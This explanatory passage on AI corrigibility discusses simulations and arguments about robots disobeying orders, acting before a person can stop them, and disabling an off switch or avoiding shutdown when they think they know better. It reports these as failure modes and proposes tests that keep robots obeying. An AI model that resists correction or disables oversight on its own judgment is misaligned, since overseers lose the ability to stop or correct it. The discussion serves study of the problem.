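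In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out features that the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and it still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

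A robot can make the same kind of mistake about an off switch. In the example above, a robot that is 70% confident should wait for a person who is right 90% of the time, because waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 4. It will act at once if it wrongly calculates that the person is right only 60% of the time, or if it is 95% confident when the evidence supports only 70%. Either error loses an average of 2 per action and takes away the person's chance to stop the robot.

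Ryan Carey raised this objection, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises. A machine that starts with wrong assumptions about how rational people are, or what they value, may resist correction even though its designers built it to defer. A machine that can learn about people's wishes in some other way may also have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

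*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and others that even a machine with the right goals can avoid being shut down if it knows something that the person doesn't. If a robot can see that a bridge is safe and its supervisor can't, the supervisor may stop it unnecessarily. But a robot with a faulty sensor could also calculate that the bridge is safe when it isn't, and the supervisor would then be right to stop it.

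The study of bail judges shows how hard it is to measure human error. Angelova and colleagues had 37,855 cases, but without the near-random assignment of judges, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Even an accurate average would give a machine the wrong estimate for the one judge in ten who did better than the algorithm.

Milli and colleagues propose that a robot should test its model before relying on it. In their simulations, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether its model could explain each one separately. If it often failed, the model was probably missing something, and the robot kept obeying. This prevented much of the simulated harm from missing features. It would not have helped the woman with the headaches, because the robot's model could have explained her order for tea by assuming that she liked tea.
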